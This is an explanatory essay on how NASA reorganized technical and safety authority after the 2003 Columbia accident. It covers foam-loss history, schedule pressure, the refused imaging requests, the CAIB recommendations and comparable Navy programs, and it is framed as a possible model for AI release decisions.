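# NASA's independent technical authority after the Columbia accident, and its use as a model for AI release decisions

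## How NASA decides to launch, and what changed after Columbia

At NASA, technical authority is the power to set technical requirements, rule on exceptions to them, and agree or refuse to agree that a risk is acceptable. It is held outside a program's chain of command. NASA set up a formal technical authority after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Until then, the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule had also controlled its engineering and safety work. NASA has since redesigned the authority, overruled it, and extended it to spacecraft the agency does not own. Companies that release frontier AI models (the most capable systems of their day) also have to decide when a risky system is ready, with much less history to draw on. NASA's record is one place to look for what works, but it is hard to understand without some idea of how the agency decides to launch.

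Columbia lifted off from Florida on 16 January 2003 on science mission STS-107. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank, which held the fuel for the orbiter's ascent, and hit the orbiter's left wing. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), the foam opened a breach in the wing's heat protection, and when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the aluminum structure behind it until the wing failed. Mission Control received its last signal at 8:59 a.m. Eastern time. Videos from the ground show the orbiter disintegrating less than a minute later, about 15 minutes before its scheduled landing. All seven astronauts died. The CAIB gave NASA's organization as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. The board's chairman, Hal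 Gehman, attributed the organizational cause to the loss of "checks and balances" inside the agency, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

### Who has a say

The *program manager* is responsible for a program's cost, schedule, performance and safety. In 2003, the shuttle's program manager had a safety staff of one person. The manager remained responsible for safety after the accident. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides on the reformed arrangement, describes the manager as ultimately responsible for the safe conduct of the program.

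Most of the engineers and safety specialists who work on a spacecraft belong to one of NASA's *centers*. The main ones for the shuttle were Johnson Space Center in Houston, Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The centers lend these people to programs, so a center's engineers may spend years on a vehicle whose budget the center doesn't control.

Two offices at *headquarters* in Washington mattered for a shuttle launch. The Office of Space Flight oversaw the shuttle program. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance wrote safety policy for the whole agency, screened the preparations for each flight, and signed off on them at the end. Both reported to the *Administrator*, the head of NASA. Since the reform, the agency's charts have shown two lines of authority leading up to the Administrator's office. The programmatic line goes through the directorates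 that run the missions, and the technical line has branches for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. The lines meet only at the top, so a disagreement that neither side will drop can go all the way to the Administrator.

All of these people exercise their say in a series of meetings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records how the series went for Columbia:

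- 9 January: the main review, with the head of the Office of Space Flight normally in the chair. Every principal manager and organization declared itself ready.
- 14 January: the Mission Management Team, a group of managers from engineering, safety, operations and the contractor's side, met to deal with whatever was still open. It met again the next morning to see late test data.
- 16 January, ten past midnight: a last meeting before ground crews began to fill the external tank.
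- 16 January, with nine minutes left on the countdown clock: a poll of the team. All members reported GO, and the acting manager of launch integration gave the final GO. Columbia left the ground at 10:39 a.m.

Engineering and safety staff attended these meetings and took part in the poll, but the chairs came from the part of NASA responsible for flying on time. The acting manager of launch integration ran every meeting from the 14th on, and the chair of the Mission Management Team reported directly to the shuttle's program manager.

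### The working vocabulary

A *requirement* is a stated property that hardware or a procedure must have before flight. For example, the rings that attached the solid rocket boosters to the external tank had to have a safety factor of 1.4, meaning they had to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expected in operation.

A *waiver* is formal permission to fly although the hardware does not meet a requirement. Shortly before Columbia's launch, tests showed that some of the ring material was weaker than the rules allowed. The problem was first taken up at the midnight meeting on launch day, where the factor of 1.4 was waived based on an analysis of the loads expected on that flight. Elsewhere in its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that the chair cut the factor to 1.25 to accommodate the launch schedule, after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review.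 The rings played no part in the accident. But a program official had lowered a safety margin about ten hours before liftoff, and neither account mentions anyone outside the program whose agreement the chair needed.

Waivers were common. NASA kept a list of shuttle components whose failure could do serious harm, and 4,222 of its entries were failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found waivers for 3,233 of them, about three quarters. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. That is often a good reason, but it is harder to defend leaving more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for ten years.

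A *hazard* is a condition that threatens safe operation. NASA and its contractors described hazards in reports, which managers used to weigh the risk and justify the flight. Debris striking the orbiter's heat protection had its own hazard report years before such a strike destroyed Columbia. A report showed only that someone had noticed the hazard. Many relied on words such as "believed", or on the argument that earlier flights had returned safely.

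*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after engineers have designed, tested and repaired what they can. Before the shuttle flew again after the Columbia accident, NASA changed the external tank and the heat protection, but it could fully test some of the materials and processes only in space. It therefore accepted a residual risk on the first two flights and used them partly to collect the missing data. *Risk acceptance* is the recorded decision to go ahead with a known residual risk, and an accountable official must make it.

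The *flight readiness review* is a meeting usually held about two weeks before a shuttle launch. Each responsible organization says whether it is ready, and senior managers hear the reasons for accepting whatever risk remains. Columbia's review was held on 9 January. Participants discussed a crack in a ball strut tie rod assembly, a defective connector pin in a booster and several other items, and assigned no further work. They did not discuss the foam that had come off the tank on a flight three months earlier.

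Senior officials sign the *Certificate of Flight Readiness* at the end of that review. Columbia's certificate had one exception, for the tie rod assembly, because tests on it were due to finish only the day before launch. By signing, officials attest to the fact that their organizations have done their preparatory work and make the judgment to accept the remaining risk. An official who will not sign can record a *non-concurrence*, which sends the decision to a higher level but is not by itself a final veto. NASA kept the certificate after it retired the shuttle. Its 72-page *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) sets out the procedure for the Commercial Crew Program, which buys seats for astronauts on company spacecraft.

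### Four things that "independent" can mean

Since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, outside reviewers had been telling NASA to make its safety organization independent, and NASA could usually point to an office that looked independent on its organization chart. Part of the trouble is that "independent" can mean at least four different things.

Before Columbia, programs bought safety work from NASA's centers, so a program's budget determined how much it could buy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the experts hired to oversee programs depended on those programs for their livelihoods. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had made much the same complaint in 1990, but in 2003 NASA still had no central fund for safety. Under the reformed rules, as NASA told its staff in 2007, nobody whose pay comes from a program can hold technical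 authority over it. Engineers paid by a program have only the influence that comes with their expertise.

An engineer can be paid from a neutral budget and still need the program manager's good opinion to get the next job. In 2003 a single division chief at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters safety at critical points in the process. He also organized the safety staff's own review before each launch, so he was expected to assess his own activities independently. The 2007 rules bar people from grading their own work, but on some programs they allow the engineer who holds technical authority to also serve as the program's systems engineering manager, if the program manager concurs in the appointment. An engineer with both roles cannot decide on changes or waivers to requirements at that level unless another holder of technical authority, who does not have both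 roles, concurs.

At NASA, whoever agreed to establish a requirement must also agree to change or waive it, unless they have formally delegated that power. NASA's training slides use a pressure tank as an example. Suppose an agency-wide standard requires a safety factor of N, and a project sets itself a stricter factor of N + m because of concerns about a new kind of tank. The project owns the extra m and can drop it freely, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below N, because the technical authority set N. If this rule had applied to the booster rings, and the 1.4 requirement had belonged to an authority outside the program, the chair of the midnight meeting could not have settled the matter alone.

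A task force that reviewed the shuttle's contracts in 2002 found no independent safety function with the power to halt a mission. It proposed that the readiness certificate require three keys, held by NASA, the contractor that operated the shuttle, and an independent safety body, any of which could stop the launch by withholding its key. The CAIB did not think this a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight preparations. The rules NASA had adopted by 2007 are more qualified. The agency's safety chief may suspend any operation in an extreme case. Otherwise, a program manager who faces a formal dissent from the technical authority may go ahead "at risk" while the dissent is pending, provided that the next level up in both the program and technical authority lines knows about it.

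An authority can have some of these four without the others, as has happened at NASA, and people who call one independent have usually checked one or two. In 2003 the headquarters safety office signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, so it formally had some power over the launch. But it relied on center safety groups that were funded by the programs and could not do detailed analysis of their own, so it was poorly placed to judge when to refuse. A project's chief engineer under the 2007 rules is in nearly the opposite position. The engineer's salary comes from outside the project, and the project is bound by the technical side's rulings on its own requirements. If the engineer has a concern that none of those requirements covers, however, the project may treat it as one opinion among several, and the engineer can only dissent.

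### Timeline, 2003 to 2026

The last two entries concern Starliner, the spacecraft Boeing built under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first crewed flight began on 5 June 2024 and lasted 93 days instead of the planned eight to fourteen, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Propulsion failures left the spacecraft without full control for a time as it approached the station, and NASA decided not to bring its two astronauts home in it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that they stayed in orbit for more than eight months and returned on another vehicle.

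- **1 February 2003:** Columbia breaks up during re-entry.
- **26 August 2003:** The CAIB publishes its report and calls for an independent technical authority.
- **2003:** NASA sets up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) to run tests and analyses with money that the programs do not control.
- **2004–2005:** NASA's chief engineer issues technical warrants, each of which gives a named engineer authority over one system or discipline.
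- **2005–2006:** NASA replaces the warrants with an authority that runs through its engineering organization.
- **July 2006:** NASA launches the shuttle Discovery although its chief engineer and its safety chief had voted no-go.
- **September 2024:** Starliner returns to Earth without its crew.
- **19 February 2026:** NASA releases a 311-page report on the Starliner flight and puts the flight in its gravest class of mishap.

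## Recognizing that the schedule is making the decisions

Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. NASA's original requirements forbade the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. The orbiter's heat protection only had to withstand impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, because its designers assumed that only tiny pieces would reach it. After the shuttle's first flight, by Columbia in April 1981, more than 300 of the orbiter's tiles needed replacing. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia for launch if they had known about the debris in advance. The shuttle then flew another 112 times, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, debris hit it every time. Much of the board's report explains how a competent agency came to accept these impacts. The launch schedule was part of the reason, though a smaller part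 than people often remember.

### How a broken requirement became routine

NASA's main defense was to classify a problem as an *In-Flight Anomaly*, which meant a named organization had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The program usually classified foam losses this way, but over the years it required less and less before closing them.

The biggest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramps, wedges shaped by hand that covered the fittings joining the orbiter to the tank. The left ramp lost foam on seven known flights, about one in ten of those with usable pictures. NASA overlooked two of the seven until the CAIB made it recheck its images. After the first loss, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the paperwork for the next launch did not mention fixing the cause of the foam loss.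 By 1990 people at readiness reviews were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it added repair time between flights. In March 1992, for the first time, a shuttle launched with a foam anomaly still open.

That June a 26-by-10-inch piece of foam broke away and caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two offices each opened an anomaly. The office responsible for making the shuttle's parts work together closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. The tank project closed the other, concluding that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. These findings differ under NASA's definitions, because "no safety-of-flight issue" means there is no threat to the crew or vehicle, and so no risk to accept. People in the program came to use the two terms almost interchangeably.

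In 1997 Columbia returned with 308 debris hits. Over the next nine flights NASA thinned the foam on part of the tank and put vent holes in the foam, then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The CAIB pointed out that this was the level before 1997.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. NASA engineers judged new damage against the "experience base" of earlier flights, and they worried less about a strike that was "in-family", meaning that it resembled earlier strikes. Every safe landing added to the experience base, so repeated violations of the tank's requirement made the next one look more ordinary, and the standard fell without anyone having to decide to lower it.

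The same thing had happened before the loss of Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster joints on several flights, and managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton-Thiokol, came to accept the damage because the flights had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not evidence of safety. The parallel is close, but the CAIB's endorsement of Vaughan's idea is not independent support for it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The record of how NASA closed its foam anomalies is persuasive even without Vaughan's theory.

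NASA had better tools than comparison with past flights. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that failing tiles would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in a thousand, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk. They also found that 15 percent of the tile area carried about 85 percent of the risk, so managers could see where to put their effort. NASA wrote to thank them two years later, but in the CAIB's view it never made full use of the work.

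### The foam loss of October 2002

On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis, on mission STS-112, lost about 240 cubic inches of foam from its left bipod ramp. The foam gouged the insulation on a booster's attachment ring. NASA's launch-film analysts recommended the usual In-Flight Anomaly label. The program's requirements board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The board had never treated a known loss of bipod foam that way before.

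The milder label mattered because an action did not have to be closed before the next launch. The tank project's answer was due on 5 December, but the next mission, STS-113, was scheduled to launch on 10 November. The program later moved the due date again, to after Columbia's planned return, so it had arranged to fly two missions before learning why the foam had come off.

At the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued for flying. He said that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced people had applied the foam, that no foam loss had ever caused "safety of flight" damage, and that another loss was no more or less likely than before. The design had changed. The CAIB observed that his last point could equally have been worded to say that another loss was just as likely as before. NASA's headquarters safety office also calculated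 a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area, but it counted the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen a loss, and left out three known losses from the left.

One senior official, headquarters safety chief Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank project's wording and asked for an assessment of the hazard. Participants agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new wording was more honest, but it changed neither the tank nor the launch date. At Columbia's review in January, nobody had to raise the subject because the rules required discussion of open anomalies but not open actions.

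Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she reread the argument for flying STS-113 and wrote to Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, but neither had challenged the argument there.

### The date that would not move

The CAIB wanted to know why the program had treated this foam loss differently from the others. It attributed this partly to habit and partly to a launch date, 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was supposed to carry up Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and late. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation, and the agency feared losing their support for anything beyond the core.

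The date was reasonable enough at first. It came out of a 2001 planning exercise that limited the shuttle to four station flights a year, and managers assumed they could move the date if necessary. By late summer 2002, delays had used up the slack in the schedule, but the date had not changed. Meeting it would take ten launches in less than 16 months.

Headquarters enforced the Node 2 launch date mostly by paying attention to it. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and the schedule margin left before that launch typically took up more than half of their slides. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to the date.

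By December 2002 the schedule had no margin left. Endeavour, the orbiter that set the pace, had zero days to spare in preparing for each of its three flights up to and including Node 2. The station's managers also reported zero days of margin. Both programs had been finding time by cutting back tests and inspections, running tasks in parallel and planning work over the holidays. A third shift at Kennedy, starting in March, would gain another eight days per flight. Even so, the managers' charts showed 45 days of schedule risk for the shuttle and a most likely launch date between 19 March and 19 April, alongside the unchanged target of 19 February.

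Columbia's science mission wasn't going to the station, but it affected the plan because NASA meant to refit the orbiter for station flights as soon as it landed. STS-113 was going to the station, and if it slipped past early December, the crew waiting there would exceed the agreed limit of 180 days in orbit.

Senior managers told the CAIB that nobody had felt undue pressure to hold the date. Workers in both programs said the opposite, and the Board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workers.

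### Three requests for a picture

The film analysts found the strike on Columbia's wing the morning after launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, in one case because the lens was badly maintained. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend and estimated that a block of foam up to 20 inches long had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour). These early estimates were very good. The Board's investigators later put the foam's mass at about 1.67 pounds. In July 2003 they fired a similar piece at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

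Nobody had run such a test when Columbia was in orbit. A Debris Assessment Team of NASA and contractor engineers relied on Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Experiments had validated Crater for pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had exaggerated the damage in small tests and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. For the carbon panels along the wing's leading edge, they had a similar formula based on ice, which predicted that anything hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they reasoned that it would not penetrate because foam was lighter than ice.

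They knew how uncertain all of this was, and the military could photograph Columbia in orbit. The CAIB counted three separate requests for pictures.

| Date | Who asked whom | How the request ended |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the film analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale phoned a Defense Department representative on 22 January, and Ham stopped the effort that morning |
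| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin phoned the Defense Department to ask what it would take, and Ham's cancellation ended this effort too |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the assessment team, e-mailed Paul Shack, who managed the shuttle engineering office at Johnson | Shack replied the next day that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside images |

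Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked several managers, who each said they had none, but she never asked the team analyzing the strike. NASA then called off the military's preparations no more than 90 minutes after they began. The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although Ham was responding mainly to the calls by Hale and Austin.

Ham worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the CAIB obtained, she also said that even if the pictures showed damage, "we couldn't do anything about it". Other managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. The Board also examined rescue and repair options that might have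 brought the crew home.

NASA had handled a similar strike differently in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis. On the second day of that flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 dings and a missing tile, and a thick aluminum plate that happened to lie under the gap may have prevented a burn-through. Columbia carried no arm, which made pictures from outside more valuable.

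### Having to prove the danger

On 22 January a contractor manager told Pam Madera, the assessment team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. When investigators later asked team members what a mandatory need was, most of them shrugged. The engineers wanted pictures because they could not tell how bad the damage was, but to get the pictures they would have had to show that it was bad.

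A program normally has to show that a flight is safe, so it waits if the engineers do not know. If the engineers instead have to show that the flight is *unsafe*, the program treats their uncertainty as a reason to continue. The Challenger investigators described this reversal in 1986, when Morton-Thiokol had to prove that it was not safe to launch. The reversal happened again in 2024 during the Starliner flight.

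Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal to get pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its final briefing but dropped the idea. Its members told the CAIB that anyone who raised contrary views about a mission's safety risked ridicule from peers and managers.

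The engineers' uncertainty was reported less fully at each level of management. On the morning of 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's results that they lined the hallway. The team explained that it did not know where the foam had hit and that it had used Crater far outside its limits. An hour later Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarized the work for Ham's team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that the analysis did not show a burn-through. Ham restated this as meaning that there was no safety issue, though some tiles might need replacing, and the official minutes left out the discussion.

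### Why the safety staff stayed silent

Safety representatives attended all three groups' meetings and went along with the analysis without questioning it. The strike appears twice in the safety console's log for the 16-day flight. On 22 January Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the question of pictures with the official responsible for shuttle safety at Johnson and with O'Connor. The Johnson official had heard that the strike was in-family, O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers, and neither took the question further.

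NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Board found that this was not true in practice and that safety staff had stayed silent. It attributed their silence partly to funding, since the programs paid for the safety staff at the centers, and partly to decisions made after the Challenger accident. In 1986, the commission investigating that accident had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to exercise it. NASA created the office but did not give it direct authority. Ten years later, a new contract gave United Space Alliance much of the responsibility for shuttle safety. With that change, NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its own expertise.

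Money explains the center staff's behavior better than it explains that of O'Connor, who worked at headquarters and had been willing to challenge the tank project in October. In January, he seems to have had no analysis of the strike besides the one the program's own engineers and contractors were doing. Even a well-placed official has little basis for objecting to a decision if all the information comes from the people making it.

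### How much the schedule explains

In its formal statement of organizational causes, the CAIB lists schedule pressure alongside causes such as the compromises behind the shuttle's original design, years of tight budgets, shifting priorities, the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one, and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight. On Node 2, the Board writes in one finding that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, but elsewhere that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia".

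A stronger version of the story, in which managers overrode their engineers to protect a launch date, is often told but only partly true. The program downgraded the October foam loss just as its schedule margin was running out, and most of Ham's questions about Columbia's foam were really about whether it would delay the next mission. But NASA had been closing foam anomalies on weak grounds since 1983, long before Node 2 was on the schedule. The shuttle program had also lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. And the engineers never told managers that Columbia was in danger. On 27 January a group of them at Johnson, including Rocha, agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, though most still wanted the pictures. Managers were wrong to refuse them the means of finding out, but they did not overrule a warning.

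The evidence about managers' motives is also weaker than the evidence about the schedule. The CAIB inferred, reasonably, that the Node 2 countdown and the station crew's 180-day limit were "surely in the back of managers' minds" when they approved STS-113.

Without the Node 2 date, the program would probably still have flown with foam as an accepted risk, as it did in 1992. The date's most likely effect was to limit how long a question could stay open. It made waiting for the tank project's answer harder, and after so many safe landings hardly anyone thought the answer was worth a delay. If that is right, a looser schedule alone would not have fixed the problem, and the Board's recommendations accordingly addressed who controls technical requirements as well as launch dates.

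### What someone inside could have noticed

Anyone who compared a few documents could have seen most of the signs before the accident, but none of them proves much alone. The CAIB said that aggressive schedules are often a mark of a healthy institution. It was also looking back from a disaster, without a count of the organizations that show the same signs and come to no harm. The signs are therefore better used as reasons to reopen a particular decision than as proof that the schedule is making the decisions.

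- The answer to a safety question is due after the next launch. It takes two dates to check this, and in October 2002 both were on the program's calendar.
- A recurring problem gets a milder label although nobody has run a new test or changed the hardware.
- The argument for going ahead consists mainly of earlier successes. A useful check is to ask what result would have counted against it.
- The program regains lost days by dropping checks. Some savings are harmless, so it helps to list them and mark those that removed a test or an inspection.
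- The official target stays put after the program's own forecast has moved past it.
- Managers respond to a request for data by asking who made it and whether it came through the right channel.
- A summary for senior managers is more confident than the analysis behind it. Someone who sat through both of the meetings on 24 January could have heard the difference within an hour.

Another check is to ask people at different levels whether there is schedule pressure. Anyone at NASA could have done this in 2002, the year before the accident. In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003), the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, recalls that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers, also "to a person", said there was a lot of it.

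## Deciding what an independent authority must control

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board weighed three ways to make the shuttle program safer. NASA could improve its policies and procedures, which the Board thought worthwhile but too limited. It could ground the shuttle, but the Board thought the shuttle could and should keep flying. Or it could change the organization that controlled the shuttle's technology, which the Board believed had the best chance of working. Four of its recommendations follow from that choice:

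- R7.5-1: NASA should establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them.
- R7.5-2: The headquarters safety office should have direct line authority over the shuttle's entire safety organization, and its own resources.
- R7.5-3: NASA should reorganize the shuttle's integration office so that it can integrate every element of the program, including the orbiter.
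- R9.1-1: NASA should prepare a detailed plan for the other three before the shuttle flies again, and report to Congress every year on its progress.

Nine days after the report came out, Hal Gehman explained R7.5-1 to Congress. He said the Board had specified how the authority should function but had deliberately not drawn an organization chart, because the Board would not be around to adjust it (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). Sheila Widnall, a Board member and MIT professor, compared the recommendation to a set of boundary conditions. She expected NASA to challenge some of its own basic assumptions as it worked out the details.

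### The eight functions

Recommendation R7.5-1 lists eight things the authority must do "as a minimum". The Board's findings include at least one failure that corresponds to each, though the Board didn't match them itself.

The authority would develop and maintain the technical standards for every project in the shuttle program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the program's existing requirements were as clearly documented as the Navy's but easier to waive. Some subjects had almost no standard. NASA's only guidance on hazard analysis, for example, was a list of available tools, so engineers analyzed hazards differently from one system to the next.

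The independent authority would also be the only body that could grant waivers. A committee that reviewed the shuttle's risk management in 1988 had already called NASA's waiver decisions subjective and said their justifications seemed slanted toward proving the design safe. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the only way he could see to catch dangers like the foam was to have people with no interest in cost or schedule review every departure from the specifications.

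Power over formal waivers might not have been enough to catch the foam problem, though, because managers mostly kept flying by closing anomalies or giving them milder labels. The authority would therefore decide which events counted as anomalies. Before Columbia, responsibility for the bipod foam had moved between the orbiter's office and the tank's office, and sometimes nobody declared an anomaly.

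Those labels also affected the data available for the authority's work, which would include analyzing trends and risks from individual subsystems upward. NASA's problem database included foam strikes on the orbiter's heat protection only if someone had declared an In-Flight Anomaly, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this hid the full extent of the trend. The database was also so cumbersome that only its most expert users could make good use of the section on waivers.

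The authority would own the hazard reports and the *failure mode and effects analyses*, which identify how each part can fail and what would happen next. Hazard Report 37 covered debris striking the orbiter. The Board considered it useless for making decisions, yet the program did not challenge it at the October 2002 readiness review. An owner outside the program could have rewritten the report.

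Integrated hazard analysis covers the shuttle as a whole. The program had not required Boeing to do this analysis since 2001, and Boeing analyzed hazards only within subsystems. That approach is poorly suited to a problem like foam, which comes off one project's hardware and damages another's. Nobody in program management was responsible for a combined assessment of risk above the subsystem level.

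The authority would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The safety staff already held their own review before launches, but the program didn't officially recognize it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rated the review only marginally effective because it wasn't supported by independent analysis.

The last function is to approve the terms of the shuttle's *recertification*, a full examination of a vehicle that is to fly beyond its original design life. The orbiters were 10 to 20 years old. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003), the third part of its report, describes carbon panels that were losing mass and signs of corrosion that NASA had put off investigating. The Board wanted recertification before any flights after 2010, down to the level of materials. (R7.5-1 gives the number of this recommendation as R9.1-1, but it is R9.2-1.)

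Some of these functions give the authority more power than others. The authority can stop a program that doesn't meet a standard, because only the authority can grant waivers. "Independently verify launch readiness" is vaguer, because R7.5-1 does not specify what happens if the authority finds a shuttle unready and the program disagrees. The Board had endorsed a power to shut down launch preparations, but did not write it into the recommendation. Anyone who copies the list has to decide whether "verify" includes a veto.

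### Money and deadlines

R7.5-1 ends with the condition that headquarters fund the authority directly and that the authority have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

The first half addresses the old complaint that programs paid the people who were supposed to check them. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the authority's staff would also be rewarded for raising problems.

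Neutral funding would not be enough if the same engineers also had to deliver a launch on time, because they would face the same dilemma as the program manager. Gehman said the manager had so much authority that he could trade safety upgrades against the schedule, or research against costs. The second half of the condition removes responsibility for schedule and cost, so the authority has nothing to gain from such a trade.

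The Board wanted the authority to be independent of the shuttle program but not of NASA. Funding it from headquarters protects it from a program manager rushing to meet a launch date, but not necessarily from a NASA Administrator doing the same, since headquarters had itself been pushing the Node 2 launch date.

An independent authority also costs money. Gehman warned Congress that NASA would have to hire people for the authority and give them careers there, and would need lawmakers' help to do it. He thought none of the Board's recommendations were terrifically expensive, but the Board had deliberately not considered costs, so this was only his impression.

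### Safety, integration and the plan

*Line authority* in R7.5-2 means the power to direct people's work. The headquarters safety office had lacked that power since its creation. Under R7.5-2, the shuttle's safety staff would report to that office.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw that a stronger safety office would not remove the need for a separate engineering authority. Safety staff who questioned the program's decisions had to win an argument against people who were almost always better informed. Someone who owns a requirement does not have to win that argument, because the program cannot depart from the requirement without their agreement.

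R7.5-3 concerns the integration office, an office inside the program that was supposed to make sure the shuttle's parts worked together. It handled every system except the orbiter. The orbiter's managers outranked the office's managers and usually sent nobody to its control board meetings. An outside authority can analyze how foam might hit a wing, but the program still needs someone who can get the tank's engineers and the orbiter's engineers to fix the problem together.

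None of these three changes had to be complete before the next launch. Of the recommendations about them, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* lists only R9.1-1, the plan for making the changes, as required before return to flight. The Board thought it unreasonable to expect such large changes in so short a time. It also expected the memory of Columbia to keep everyone careful for a while, but worried more about the years after that, when vigilance would fade as it had before.

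The plan was a way to commit NASA to the reform while the shuttle was still grounded. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, said that he and Ralph Hall, its senior minority member, had suggested a recommendation of this kind to Gehman that summer. Widnall called the idea "inspired". But NASA could satisfy the condition with a document, and once the shuttle launched, Congress and the White House would lose their easiest means of pressure. The annual reports, tied to the budget review, were meant to replace some of that pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that it had not settled how to follow up, and left enforcement to the White House and Congress, the only bodies NASA answers to.

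### Three organizations the Board admired

The Board took its main ideas from two Navy programs and a nonmilitary research center that works for the Air Force.

| Organization | What it controls | What others keep | Record, as the Board gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to prevent submarine flooding | One organization has the final say on technical requirements, and another verifies compliance | Program managers run their programs but need both organizations' approval to adapt a requirement | No figures; the Board says it has proved its value |
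| Naval Reactors, run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy | All aspects of naval nuclear propulsion, from research to disposal, including the limits on operation | The fleet operates and maintains the ships day to day | More than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident |
| Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center | Independent verification that a launch vehicle is ready, confirmed in a formal letter | The Air Force program office acquires the vehicle and receives the letter | A 2.9 percent probability of launch failure, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector |

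The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. Submarines that had not yet passed the new certification could still sail, but the Navy restricted how deep they could go and how they could maneuver, so the program's decisions had an immediate effect. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, as well as a separate office that oversees them. The director serves for at least eight years, and the program records the reason for every technical requirement so that an engineer who later wants to relax one can find out why it was set. Leaders encourage dissent, and if nobody dissents, management must do the critical examination itself. Since 1996 the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people the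 lessons of NASA's Challenger accident, and the Board found no comparable effort at NASA.

The Aerospace Corporation follows a launch vehicle from design requirements to post-flight review. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it didn't have to rely on the manufacturer's analysis. But the Board described its power as one of verification, and it sends its letter to a program office that can presumably weigh it against other things. The case for taking the power to grant waivers away from program managers therefore rests mainly on the two Navy programs.

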